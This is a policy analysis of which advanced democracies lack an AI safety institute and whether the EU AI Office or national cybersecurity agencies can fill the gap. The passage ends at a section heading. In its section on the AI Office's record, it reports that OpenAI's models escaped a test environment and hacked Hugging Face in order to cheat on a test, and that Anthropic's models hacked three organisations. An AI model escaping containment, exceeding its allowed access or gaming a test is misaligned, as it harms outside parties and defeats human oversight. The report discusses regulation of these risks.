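# Advanced democracies without a dedicated AI safety institute

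## What an AI safety institute is, and which democracies have none

An AI safety institute is a public body whose main task is to test advanced AI models and study their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan set up a third in February 2024. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) lists comparable bodies in ten countries and the European Union as of September 2026, not counting Germany's, which had started only days before. Not all of them use the name. Britain's now has "security" in its title, and the American one has been the Center for AI Standards and Innovation since 2025.

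Many rich democracies have no AI safety institute. Most of them belong to the EU, whose AI Office supervises the most capable models under the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI. Norway, Switzerland and New Zealand also have no institute and are outside the EU. Deciding which countries lack an institute requires knowing what the institutes do and how much a body must have of its own to count as one.

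### Frontier models and evaluations

The institutes are mainly concerned with frontier models. At the summit Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments agreed to describe these as general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models of the day. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) takes the summit's declaration as its starting point. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software and answering questions about chemistry, without its developer having built it for any of them in particular. Because a model can drop out of the definition when better ones appear, the set of models an institute is concerned with changes often.

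The Bletchley signatories also counted narrow systems, built for one kind of task, as frontier AI if their capabilities could cause comparable harm. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, want the German institute to look at such systems too, such as genome language models that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. They concede that a wide reading of "frontier" could overstretch a small institute. EU law uses a different category, "general-purpose model with systemic risk", whose developers have extra duties to assess and reduce risk. That category depends on a model's impact on the Union market and on harms that can spread at scale, rather than on how exposed any one member state is.

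An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The institutes' international network finished its first joint guidance on evaluations in 2026, and *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by the British institute, AISI, outlines the work. Evaluators first decide what they want to find out, for instance whether a model could help an unskilled person break into a computer network, and then choose benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, that bear on that question. In the next step, called elicitation, they try different instructions, tools and settings until they are reasonably sure they have seen the model's best performance, since a badly prepared test can make a dangerous model look harmless. They also have to settle how to run the model and score its output so that institutes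 can compare results. They keep logs throughout, partly to catch bugs in their own tests.

A government that hopes to rely on tests run by others faces two complications. First, a model is only part of what people use. Singapore's institute has written for the network on how to test whole AI systems, which include tools and surrounding software and need realistic test environments that are much harder to build. Second, evaluators may not publish everything. Canada's institute argues that they should be as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive details, such as data sets on chemical or biological hazards and specific techniques for defeating a model's safeguards. That seems right for security, but it means a government reading only the published version will learn how the evaluators worked and perhaps what they concluded, without the most dangerous details.

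Evaluators often test frontier models under deliberately permissive conditions. According to Wählisch, they may weaken a model's safeguards and give it tools and access to the open internet to bring out abilities that ordinary testing would miss. An outsider with a normal customer account cannot reproduce all of these conditions, because some require the developer's help.

### The British model

Britain's institute began as a more temporary body, the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 to concentrate its efforts on the most advanced models. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November, around the time of the Bletchley summit. In February 2025 it took its present name, the AI Security Institute. *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (Heijmans, Högklint and Ferreira Gomes, 2026) notes that this change came during the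 Munich Security Conference, and infers from the timing that it was an attempt to avoid looking like a judge of questions such as free expression, which might have annoyed Washington. The paper nonetheless describes the institute as working mainly on emerging risks, including the problem of keeping AI systems under control.

Araujo and colleagues treat the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" with a common design. All three are technical government bodies with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI, not AI in general. The reasoning is that health and transport authorities are better placed to handle AI in their own fields, whereas the most advanced models change so quickly that a government needs staff dedicated to keeping up with them. The institutes' central activity is evaluation, but they also do research, help write standards, and act as a go-between for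 governments, companies and academics. The British institute, for example, released its testing software, Inspect, in May 2024 so that universities, start-ups and other governments could run their own evaluations.

None of the three has regulatory powers. The British institute sits inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and tests models with their developers' permission. This arrangement is called a voluntary access agreement, and testing a model under one before its release is called pre-deployment testing. If the testers find something alarming, they can tell the company and ministers, but Wählisch points out that they cannot necessarily make the company strengthen its safeguards, delay the release or submit the model for retesting. Wählisch also sees an imbalance in this, since an institute that criticises a developer too loudly may find it harder to get access to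 the next model.

The lack of powers is partly deliberate. A company may be more willing to show an unreleased model to a scientific partner than to an authority that could use what it learns in an enforcement case, and Pralle and colleagues base much of their advice to Germany on this. They admit that access before release may be hard to get whatever the institute's legal position, and cite recent reporting on the British institute as an example.

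### From the Seoul statement to the international network

The British idea spread through summits. At the second, in Seoul on 21 May 2024, leaders adopted the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK Government, 2024). The signatories were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. They declared a "shared ambition" to develop an international network and listed what its members might do, including sharing information about models and building evaluations together.

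Germany and Italy had no institute when they signed the statement, and it did not commit them to founding one. The signatories "commend" the work of creating or expanding public institutions, "including AI Safety Institutes", but nowhere undertake to create one. The summit's main declaration, to which the statement is an annex, is even looser. In paragraph 4 of the Australian Government's copy of *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the participants support one another's efforts to build "AI safety institutes, research programmes and/or other relevant institutions including supervisory bodies". A government could satisfy that wording with a research grant or a regulator. In its press release of the same day, the UK Government instead spoke of publicly backed institutions similar to its own. Pralle and colleagues present the German institute as carrying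 out a commitment that Germany made at Seoul to support the development of such bodies. That may be true politically, but the wording did not require Germany to create an institute.

The network was founded in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. According to the mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), the founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya had not signed at Seoul. Germany and Italy had, but they were not among the founding members. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members dropped "safety institutes" from the network's name, which is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK Government's *Efforts to share best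 practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. When the network met in Seoul in mid-2026, AISI listed the same ten members.

### When an institute counts as dedicated

Membership of the network is a poor test of whether a country has an institute. The founding text covers "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices", and the second category is broad. In a paper published a month before the launch, Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions with an institute or something like one. Their count did not include Australia, Kenya or South Korea, all of which were founding members. Conversely, India is on Wählisch's list of countries with institutes but is not in the network.

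Under a stricter test, a dedicated institute has its own mandate, staff and budget, and its main task is evaluating frontier models. The first three conditions exclude cases where a ministry has added this duty to an existing agency. There, it competes with the agency's other work and can end in a reorganisation without any announcement. The fourth excludes bodies that are independent and well funded but exist for another purpose. The test does not require legal independence, because the British institute does not have it.

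Britain has a clear example of an AI safety institute. It has had a defined mission since 2023, focuses on evaluation, and has a budget of £66 million a year. It recruits its own researchers and pays them better than the rest of the civil service does. Britain's other well-known AI body, the Alan Turing Institute, was set up by a group of universities in 2015 and does research on data science and AI in the broadest sense. A country with only that kind of institute would not have a safety institute. The Netherlands would still lack one if it founded the national AI research centre that members of parliament were asking about in the summer of 2026.

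Supervisory agencies also fail the fourth condition. Whatever the size of their staff, they check whether AI systems comply with the law, which is different work from finding out what a new frontier model can do. Spain's AI supervision agency, which people sometimes mention alongside the institutes, is an example. The EU AI Office is harder to classify. It has an AI safety unit and represents the Union in the network, but it is also a regulator with a far wider brief than any first-wave institute. It probably makes most sense to say that it contains something like an institute.

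Germany is the borderline case. Its National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to establish a German AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI), and the government announced its start on 31 August. The institute has its own mandate, which does not include regulation, and its main task is that of a safety institute. Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026), a notice based on federal information, describes a body that studies leading models for cyber risks and increasingly for loss-of-control risk, the danger that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and cannot be stopped in time.

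In its first phase, DE-AISI is what the government calls a virtual institution, a core that draws on people already working at two agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) covers security, and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA) covers safety in the wider sense. DE-AISI's legal form was still undecided in August. Pralle and colleagues mention annual budgets from €60 million to at least €75 million, but these are proposals from the German debate, not appropriations. They also see a problem with the choice of agencies. The BNetzA enforces the AI Act in Germany and the BSI has enforcement powers in information security, so a developer might hesitate to share anything confidential with an institute housed between them. DE-AISI meets two conditions of the four-part test but has yet to show that it meets the other two, staff and budget, so on this evidence Germany has an AI safety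 institute but not yet a dedicated one.

### Eleven countries in December 2026

The evidence is stronger for some of the countries below than for others. For Germany and the Netherlands, it comes from government decisions or answers to parliament. For the other nine, the main evidence is that they are missing from the network's membership in mid-2026 and from Wählisch's September list. "No public decision found" does not mean that a government has said it wants no institute.

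| Country | Who tests frontier models | Is an institute planned? | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | DE-AISI, through staff of the BSI and BNetzA | Started 31 August 2026; a larger second phase is to follow | Pralle and colleagues, August 2026; Invest in Berlin, September 2026 |
| Netherlands | No national tester identified; the EU AI Office supervises, and the national cybersecurity centre follows developments | Cabinet still examining the question in November 2026 | Aerdts (2026), August, on supervision; cabinet position, November |
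| Italy | No national tester identified; the EU AI Office supervises | No public decision found | Membership and institute lists, mid-2026 and September 2026 |
| Spain | No national tester identified; the EU AI Office supervises, and a national agency supervises AI systems | No public decision found | Same lists |
| Sweden | No national tester identified; the EU AI Office supervises | No public decision found | Same lists |
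| Denmark | No national tester identified; the EU AI Office supervises | No public decision found | Same lists |
| Finland | No national tester identified; the EU AI Office supervises | No public decision found | Same lists |
| Ireland | No national tester identified; the EU AI Office supervises | No public decision found | Same lists |
| Norway | No national tester identified; not an EU member | No public decision found | Same lists |
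| Switzerland | No national tester identified; not an EU member | No public decision found | Same lists |
| New Zealand | No national tester identified; not an EU member | No public decision found | Same lists |

The Netherlands falls somewhere between testing AI models and ignoring them. In answers to parliament on 31 August 2026, Aerdts, the state secretary responsible, pointed to the AI Office as the supervisor of models with systemic risk. The national cybersecurity centre (NCSC) monitors the development of AI models that are useful for cybersecurity and keeps in touch with organisations that know about them. This monitoring may be quite good, but Aerdts did not describe the NCSC running its own tests on unreleased models.

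Public evidence is also incomplete, because a cybersecurity or intelligence service may be testing models without announcing it. Governments are reticent about related subjects. The Dutch cabinet, for example, will not publicly discuss its analyses of risky strategic dependencies, though it offers to brief parliament in confidence. Institutions are hard to hide, and governments usually like to announce them. A blank in the second column is therefore better evidence that a country has no dedicated institution than that no specialists are testing models inside an existing service.

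Of the eleven countries, only Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement in their own names. The Netherlands, Spain, Sweden, Denmark, Finland and Ireland took part at most through the EU's signature, and Norway, Switzerland and New Zealand did not take part at all. Italy is the only national signatory with no sign of an institute. It was absent from the network when it began in 2024 and still absent in 2026, and Wählisch does not list it either. Germany is now setting up an institute, and all the other national signatories have seats in the network. Italy has not broken a promise, because the signatories committed to so little.

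## The view that testing frontier models is a job for the EU

Eight of the eleven countries in the table belong to the EU. When asked who tests frontier models on their behalf, their governments can refer to the EU, as Aerdts did in the Dutch parliament in August 2026.

### The case for a single European tester

A developer that releases a model in Ireland normally releases the same model in Finland, so an Irish institute and a Finnish one would spend much of their time measuring the same abilities and faults. The harms also cross borders, since someone who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers may live in a different country from the patients.

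The law also supports this view. Article 88 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) gives the European Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it exercises through its AI Office. A national institute could ask OpenAI for access to a model, but it could not use the Act to require it. If the institute found a dangerous flaw, it would have to refer the matter to the Commission.

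People who can do the work are also scarce. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* described an office with more than 125 staff that still had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. The specialists it had attracted came from places such as Oxford, Google and Britain's institute. If the Commission found it hard to fill these posts, 27 governments recruiting from the same small pool would probably spend a lot of money outbidding one another. They would also compete for access to models. Every outside tester takes up a developer's time and adds to the number of people who know about an unreleased product, so companies have good reason to admit only a few.

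*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) warns that even two bodies, the AI Office and the British institute, could duplicate each other's work, and advises them to agree on who evaluates which systems. But it also sees some value in repetition where the methods are uncertain, because a second team may interpret the same result differently. The argument from scarcity is strong against 27 laboratories but much weaker against two or three in the larger member states. It is strongest for a country the size of Denmark or Ireland.

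### Which models the Act covers and what their developers owe

Article 51 sets out two ways for a general-purpose model to be classified as having systemic risk. The first is for models that technical tests show to have "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten million billion billion) floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication.

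Under the second route, the Commission decides that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, regardless of how much computing power was used to train it. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. It considers factors such as how many people use the model, how autonomously it can act and which tools it can access.

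A computing threshold is convenient because developers know roughly how much computing they will use before they begin training. It is also crude, because a better training method can produce the same abilities with less computing. Article 51(3) therefore requires the Commission to update the threshold as the technology changes. The second route can cover a small but dangerous model, but only if somebody notices it, which takes the same skills as evaluating models.

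Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The AI Office can therefore learn about a model before its training is complete. A government outside the Act has to rely on voluntary disclosure by the developer or on press reports for this information.

All developers of general-purpose models have some duties under Article 53, including technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. Article 55 adds four more for models with systemic risk. Their developers must:

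- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at Union level;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack.

Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a code of practice, which most of the relevant companies have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

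Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate its own model, and the AI Office reads the developer's account of the evaluation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders that raises this problem. Its signatories, who include several policy organisations and two members of the European Parliament, ask for full enforcement of the Act and the code of practice. They also argue that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to check these, including evaluation results and the amount of computing used. The Act already gives the Office the legal power to do so.

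### From a request for information to a fine

The duties on developers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. During that year, the AI Office met with companies to discuss how they assess and reduce risk, in what it calls technical compliance dialogues. The Commission still describes these as its first choice, with its formal powers in reserve for cases where dialogue is not enough.

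The first of those powers is in Article 91, which lets the Commission require companies to provide documents and other information. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

Under Article 92, the Office may test a model after consulting the AI Board, on which the member states sit. It may do so either when it lacks enough information to judge whether the developer is complying or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It can ask for access through the model's programming interface or by deeper technical means, including the source code. The Commission may also appoint independent experts to do the testing, so the Office does not need to employ a specialist in every kind of hazard.

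Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce the risk if an evaluation gives serious and substantiated grounds for concern. It can also have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the Union market. Article 101 provides for fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). A company risks a fine for refusing access as well as for breaking the rules.

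This is the best part of the case for the EU, since Britain's institute has no such powers. But the Act does not set up a licensing system, so developers can release a model without waiting for the Office to test it. The conditions in Article 92 also suggest that the powers are meant more for investigating particular cases than for routinely testing every new model.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, came into force on 27 July, a few days before enforcement began. It is best known for delaying the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or in medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while the omnibus was still being negotiated, noted that this delay would not affect the powers in Articles 91 to 93.

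The omnibus also gave the Office more to do. People use models through systems such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI has built on its own models. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the AI Office now has exclusive competence over a system when the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and its model. There are exceptions, notably where a sector has its own supervisor. The Office has all the powers of a national market surveillance authority over the systems in its charge, and it can inspect premises. The Commission must also give it adequate staff, money and equipment.

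### What national authorities check

A market surveillance authority is a national regulator that checks whether AI systems on sale in its country obey the AI Act. This job is very different from testing frontier models. In the Netherlands, for example, State Secretary Aerdts proposed ten such authorities and left general-purpose models to the European Commission in a letter to parliament dated 20 April, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (Tweede Kamer, 2026).

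Most of the ten already supervise something else. The food and consumer product authority would handle AI in toys, the labour inspectorate AI in lifts, and the health inspectorate AI in medical devices. Two financial regulators would cover banks and insurers. The data protection authority would cover most of the rest, including AI in schools and recruitment and the practices that the Act bans. The courts would have their own supervisors, to protect judicial independence.

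This makes sense for products. An inspector who knows lifts is well placed to judge whether the software in one is safe, and the manufacturer already knows whom to call. But the inspector checks whether a finished product meets the requirements for its stated purpose. A frontier model has no single purpose, and someone testing it may spend weeks trying to find out if it can do something its developer never intended. If a toy manufacturer puts a chatbot in a doll, the Dutch authority will want to know whether the doll is safe for children. It has no reason to test whether the underlying model could help someone make a nerve agent, and probably wouldn't be able to.

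Many countries have been slow to set up even this product supervision. They should have designated their authorities by 2 August 2025. In April 2026, Cullen International's *Only a few EU countries have designated competent authorities* (2026) surveyed 19 countries and found national AI laws in force only in Denmark, Finland and Italy, and proposals in another nine. The Dutch cabinet accepted that its law would be late because it wanted to design the system carefully. Until that law is in force, Dutch authorities lack the formal powers to enforce the Act. The European Parliament and Council cite delays in setting up national governance as one reason for the omnibus.

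Denmark, Finland and Italy have no institute, but they organised the supervision of AI products sooner than most of their neighbours, so neglect of AI cannot be the only reason they lack one. Their early start does little to help them with frontier models, because a country could fully staff all its market surveillance authorities and still know nothing about an unreleased model.

### The AI Office's staff and its record

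How much the Office can do with its powers depends largely on its safety unit. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, gave staffing figures in a reply to a Polish member of the European Parliament before enforcement began. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, by Pisonero Hernández, reported that the Office then had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

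Other counts differ a little. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that would use the new powers at 36 people. Three days later, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Office was taking on 38 more people to monitor AI companies. These figures may partly describe the same group, so adding them could count some people twice. Either way, a few dozen people are responsible for every frontier model on the EU market, and they have to read documents and prepare legal cases as well as test models. Pour Demain, a policy organisation that helped write the open letter to EU leaders, thinks this is too few. It recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare.

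The EU has begun to fill the leadership gaps. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and evaluation. It has also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers. The scientific panel is also at work, with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

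The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model once the public is using it. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

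Two incidents from the summer then took up much of the Office's attention. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Stan, the models reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in other software, and did all this to cheat on the test. Soon after, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during testing.

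Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says that the Office sent the two companies requests about these incidents after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. By late November it had asked for more. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

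On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which might open that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. By early December, the only known enforcement steps were requests for information. The Office had not announced a model evaluation under Article 92, an order under Article 93 or a fine. Four months is a short time to judge a regulator, and the Office moved quickly in August. But it has not yet shown that it can produce the test results that a government relying on it would need.

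### Models that are still in the laboratory

The two incidents also raise a legal problem for pre-deployment testing. Under Article 2, the Act applies to developers who place models on the Union market, but it excludes research, testing and development before then. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models caused the damage during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment, and legal experts have expressed doubts.

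The Commission could answer that Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. Stanciuc's account of the Bloomberg report suggests that officials may argue this and treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. This reading seems reasonable, at least for a model that the company later releases. It is harder to apply to one that the company never intends to sell, and the courts may have to decide.

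If the narrow reading prevails, the Office's strongest powers will begin only when a model goes on sale, while an institute with a voluntary access agreement may see the model weeks earlier. Defenders of the EU's role can reply that the duty to notify the Commission begins before release, and that companies are free to show the Office unreleased models. Both points are true, but relying on voluntary access would make the Office depend on companies' goodwill, as the British institute does.

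### National security

Article 2(3) leaves member states responsible for national security and exempts from the Act any AI system used only for military, defence or national security purposes. But the Act still covers a model that anyone can buy, even if an army buys it too, and the Commission's list of systemic risks includes cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. The AI Office can therefore test a commercial model for many of the abilities that worry a defence ministry.

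The EU cannot easily test for everything its member states need to know. Suppose the Dutch government wanted to know whether a new model could help someone attack the control software of a particular flood barrier. A realistic test would need details of that software, which the government would be very unlikely to share with the EU. The government might also want to know whether its own intelligence service could safely use the model, which is outside the Commission's remit.

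A supporter of the EU's role can accept all this and still doubt the need for an institute. Measuring what a model can do in general is the expensive part, and that work is the same for every country. Once the AI Office has done it, a national security service could add the secret part with a small team. I think this division of labour is fair in principle, but it works only if the Office's findings reach the service.

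The Act gives the AI Office no general duty to send its evaluations to national security services. Article 78 requires the Commission to keep what it learns from developers confidential, including their trade secrets. The Commission and the member states can still exchange information and warnings, so the Office may share a finding. Member states also receive some information through the AI Board. At the Board's meeting on 18 November 2026, which Ireland chaired, the Commission presented a review of technological developments. Such a review gives a ministry useful background, but it is not a test report that a cybersecurity agency could act on.

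The obvious remedy is an agreement to share results with security-cleared officials, which would cost far less than a laboratory. Some members of the European Parliament want faster action. At a committee debate in May 2026 about Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, they called the EU's rules insufficient for the security risks, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. The Commission's powers had not yet begun, so part of their complaint is now out of date. However, those powers do not settle who receives the results. Anthropic has offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, but that agency has a different job from a national intelligence service.

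### Whether developers tell a regulator less

Pralle and colleagues worried, in the case of Germany's institute, that developers may be less forthcoming with an enforcement authority. That worry applies directly to the AI Office. Thurnherr and colleagues noted that by March 2025 the British institute had evaluated 16 models, while the Office had carried out no technical evaluations.

That comparison is less damaging than it looks, because the Office was still hiring and would not have enforcement powers for another 17 months. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, describes the Office's approach in that early period as very cooperative. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers received no request in August because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Companies have a reason to be open if they expect that to spare them a formal request.

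The October requests can support either side. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents, but the Office thought them inadequate. Perhaps the companies were holding back because they were dealing with a regulator, or perhaps any tester without legal powers would have received the same documents and had to make do with them. A regulator cannot easily compel an engineer to mention something odd in a test, as they might to a trusted colleague, because it would not know to ask. I expect formal investigations to make such remarks rarer. An institute without legal powers could help fill this gap, but one or two in the whole Union might be enough.

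### Norway, Switzerland and New Zealand

Norway belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends most of the single market's rules to three countries outside the EU. Both the AI Act and the omnibus are labelled "Text with EEA relevance", which means they are candidates for the EEA agreement. Each becomes binding on Norway only after a joint committee of the EU and the EEA countries has added it to the agreement and Norway has carried it into national law, so the label alone does not place Norway under the Office's supervision. Even after those steps, Norway would be applying rules on which it had no vote.

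Switzerland and New Zealand are outside the EEA and have no part in the arrangement, but they may still benefit from it at no expense to themselves. Developers rarely build a separate version of a frontier model for each country, so if the Commission forces a company to strengthen its safeguards, users in Zurich and Auckland will probably get the stronger version too. However, the Act addresses risks at Union level, and the Commission can withdraw a model only from the Union market. Neither government can require the AI Office to investigate a risk on its behalf or share the results of an evaluation.

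## The view that existing agencies can do the work

A government that wants to know more about frontier models than it learns from the AI Office can give the work to people it already employs instead of founding an institute. All eleven countries in the table have a national cybersecurity agency or centre, and several also have defence researchers and public laboratories that study dangerous pathogens. Supporters of this view think these bodies could meet a country's own needs with clear instructions and some extra money.

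### What a new institute would have to rebuild

An established security agency has staff with clearances, computers that can hold secret material, a legal basis for receiving it, and contacts in other organisations. When a cyber incident crosses borders, the Dutch cybersecurity centre, the NCSC, coordinates the response with foreign partners. Van Weel and Aerdts (2026), in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het bericht AI-model Mythos geprezen en gevreesd*, told parliament on 1 June that it does this partly through a European network in which national response teams exchange operational information. Someone who discovers that a new model can break into a common type of hospital software needs such contacts to get a warning to the hospitals.

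A new body also takes time to set up. In 2025, the Swedish government asked for comments on an AI commission's proposals, which included a safety institute. RISE, Sweden's institute for applied research, opposed the safety institute in *Remissvar avseende AI-kommissionens slutbetänkande AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige (SOU 2025:12)* (2025), arguing that it would need a long time and a very large effort before it worked properly. RISE preferred a long-term research programme that would bring together universities, companies and public bodies and include a safety-focused national "sandbox", a protected environment for trying out AI systems. It had already begun to gather partners in what it calls the AI alliance, and thought this route would be faster.

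RISE has an interest in the programme it recommends, because it would have a large part in it. But events in the Netherlands support its point about time. In June 2026, Van Weel and Aerdts expected a study of a possible Dutch institute to run until September. At the end of August, Aerdts still expected the advisory report in September. By November it was due in December, according to *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China* (Gore-Langton, 2026). This three-month delay comes before the cabinet has decided whether it wants an institute. Germany took only twelve weeks to go from a decision to a start, but it did so by using staff from two existing agencies.

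Even people who want an institute worry about dividing up the experts. Kevin Baum, a board member of CERTAIN, a centre at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), wrote a detailed concept for a German institute with six colleagues from DFKI and other research institutions. CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* quotes him warning against simply building another centre and adding to the fragmentation. He wanted the institute to be "a roof with interfaces" to the existing authorities, AI companies, industry and science.

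The Dutch ministers Van Weel and Aerdts advised restraint when members of parliament asked whether governments should have access to Anthropic's Mythos to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. They cited independent research suggesting that less advanced models can often find such weaknesses too, and they did not want to depend on a foreign supplier that sets the terms of access. They thought the government could use AI safely for this purpose as long as it did not tie itself to one supplier.

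This is a sensible argument about buying a security tool, but it does not apply to testing. An agency can repair its own software with any model that finds enough of the faults, but to learn what an attacker could do with the best model, it has to examine that model. The ministers' argument therefore shows only that a cybersecurity agency can do its ordinary work without frontier access, while supporters of this view need to show that it can also do the testing.

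### The cybersecurity agencies

Germany's information security office, the BSI, was the most developed example of this approach before June 2026. According to BSI's *Artificial Intelligence*, the office set up a centre of excellence for AI in 2019, four years before Britain had an institute. Its researchers study how someone might attack an AI system, how AI can help defenders, and what new attacks AI makes possible. The centre also covers subjects outside ordinary computer security, including fairness, transparency and data quality, and serves as the federal government's central point of contact on AI.

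Some of this work involves testing. The BSI has examined whether systems that recognise traffic signs still work in bad weather or when the sign or camera is dirty. Since 2019 it has worked with Germany's technical inspection associations on requirements for AI in transport. Its staff also use AI to look for weaknesses in cryptography, and a BSI team won a competition at a conference on cryptographic hardware in 2020.

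For chatbots and similar systems, the BSI has mostly issued guidance. It has published a guide to the opportunities and risks of generative AI for companies and public authorities, advice on AI coding assistants written with its French counterpart, and a study of how language models change cyberattacks. The study found that these models make attacks easier for beginners to carry out and help experienced attackers work faster and on a larger scale. The BSI's overview, which covers work up to 2025, lists no test of a frontier model and gives no staff figure for the centre.

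The BSI would have had to go well beyond its traffic-sign work to test frontier models. Someone testing a traffic-sign system knows the right answer in advance, so they can alter the picture and count the mistakes, whereas someone testing a frontier model may not even know which ability to look for. The BSI's experience of attacking AI systems would help, but the office would also need access to the models. CERTAIN notes that Britain's institute was the only government body outside the United States that took part when Anthropic released Mythos. The BSI was not included, despite its seven years of respectable work on AI.

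The Dutch NCSC does less testing of its own, as far as the government has described its work. It follows the development of AI models, advises organisations and helps them deal with incidents. Van Weel and Aerdts stress that organisations are primarily responsible for their own digital defences. On 24 September 2026, the NCSC, both Dutch intelligence services, the police, the public prosecutor and two other government bodies issued a joint warning. AIVD's *AI versnelt de dreiging* (2026) says that AI is making cyberattacks larger and more complex, and calls on the leaders of organisations to prioritise cybersecurity.

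In November, the cabinet added Prometheus, an initiative meant to produce AI-driven cybersecurity tools, as IO+ reported in *Kabinet kiest eigen AI-koers met 120 miljoen euro* (2026). These measures may make Dutch computers safer whichever model an attacker uses, but the cabinet will not learn from them what the next model can do.

Italy has given its national cybersecurity agency a larger formal role. Under an AI law adopted in September 2025, the agency supervises AI systems and can inspect and fine companies. This work is market surveillance rather than testing of frontier models. In November 2023, the agency had also endorsed British-led guidelines for developers on building AI systems securely, together with the BSI and the cybersecurity centres of Norway and New Zealand. Writing the guidelines did not require the agencies to test any models.

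The Swiss government decided in February 2025 to regulate AI mainly by amending sector-specific laws, and New Zealand's AI strategy of July 2025 relies on existing laws and regulators. Both decisions fit the view that a country can manage without a new body, but they concern the regulation of AI products and do not show whether either country's security services examine frontier models.

### The research institutes

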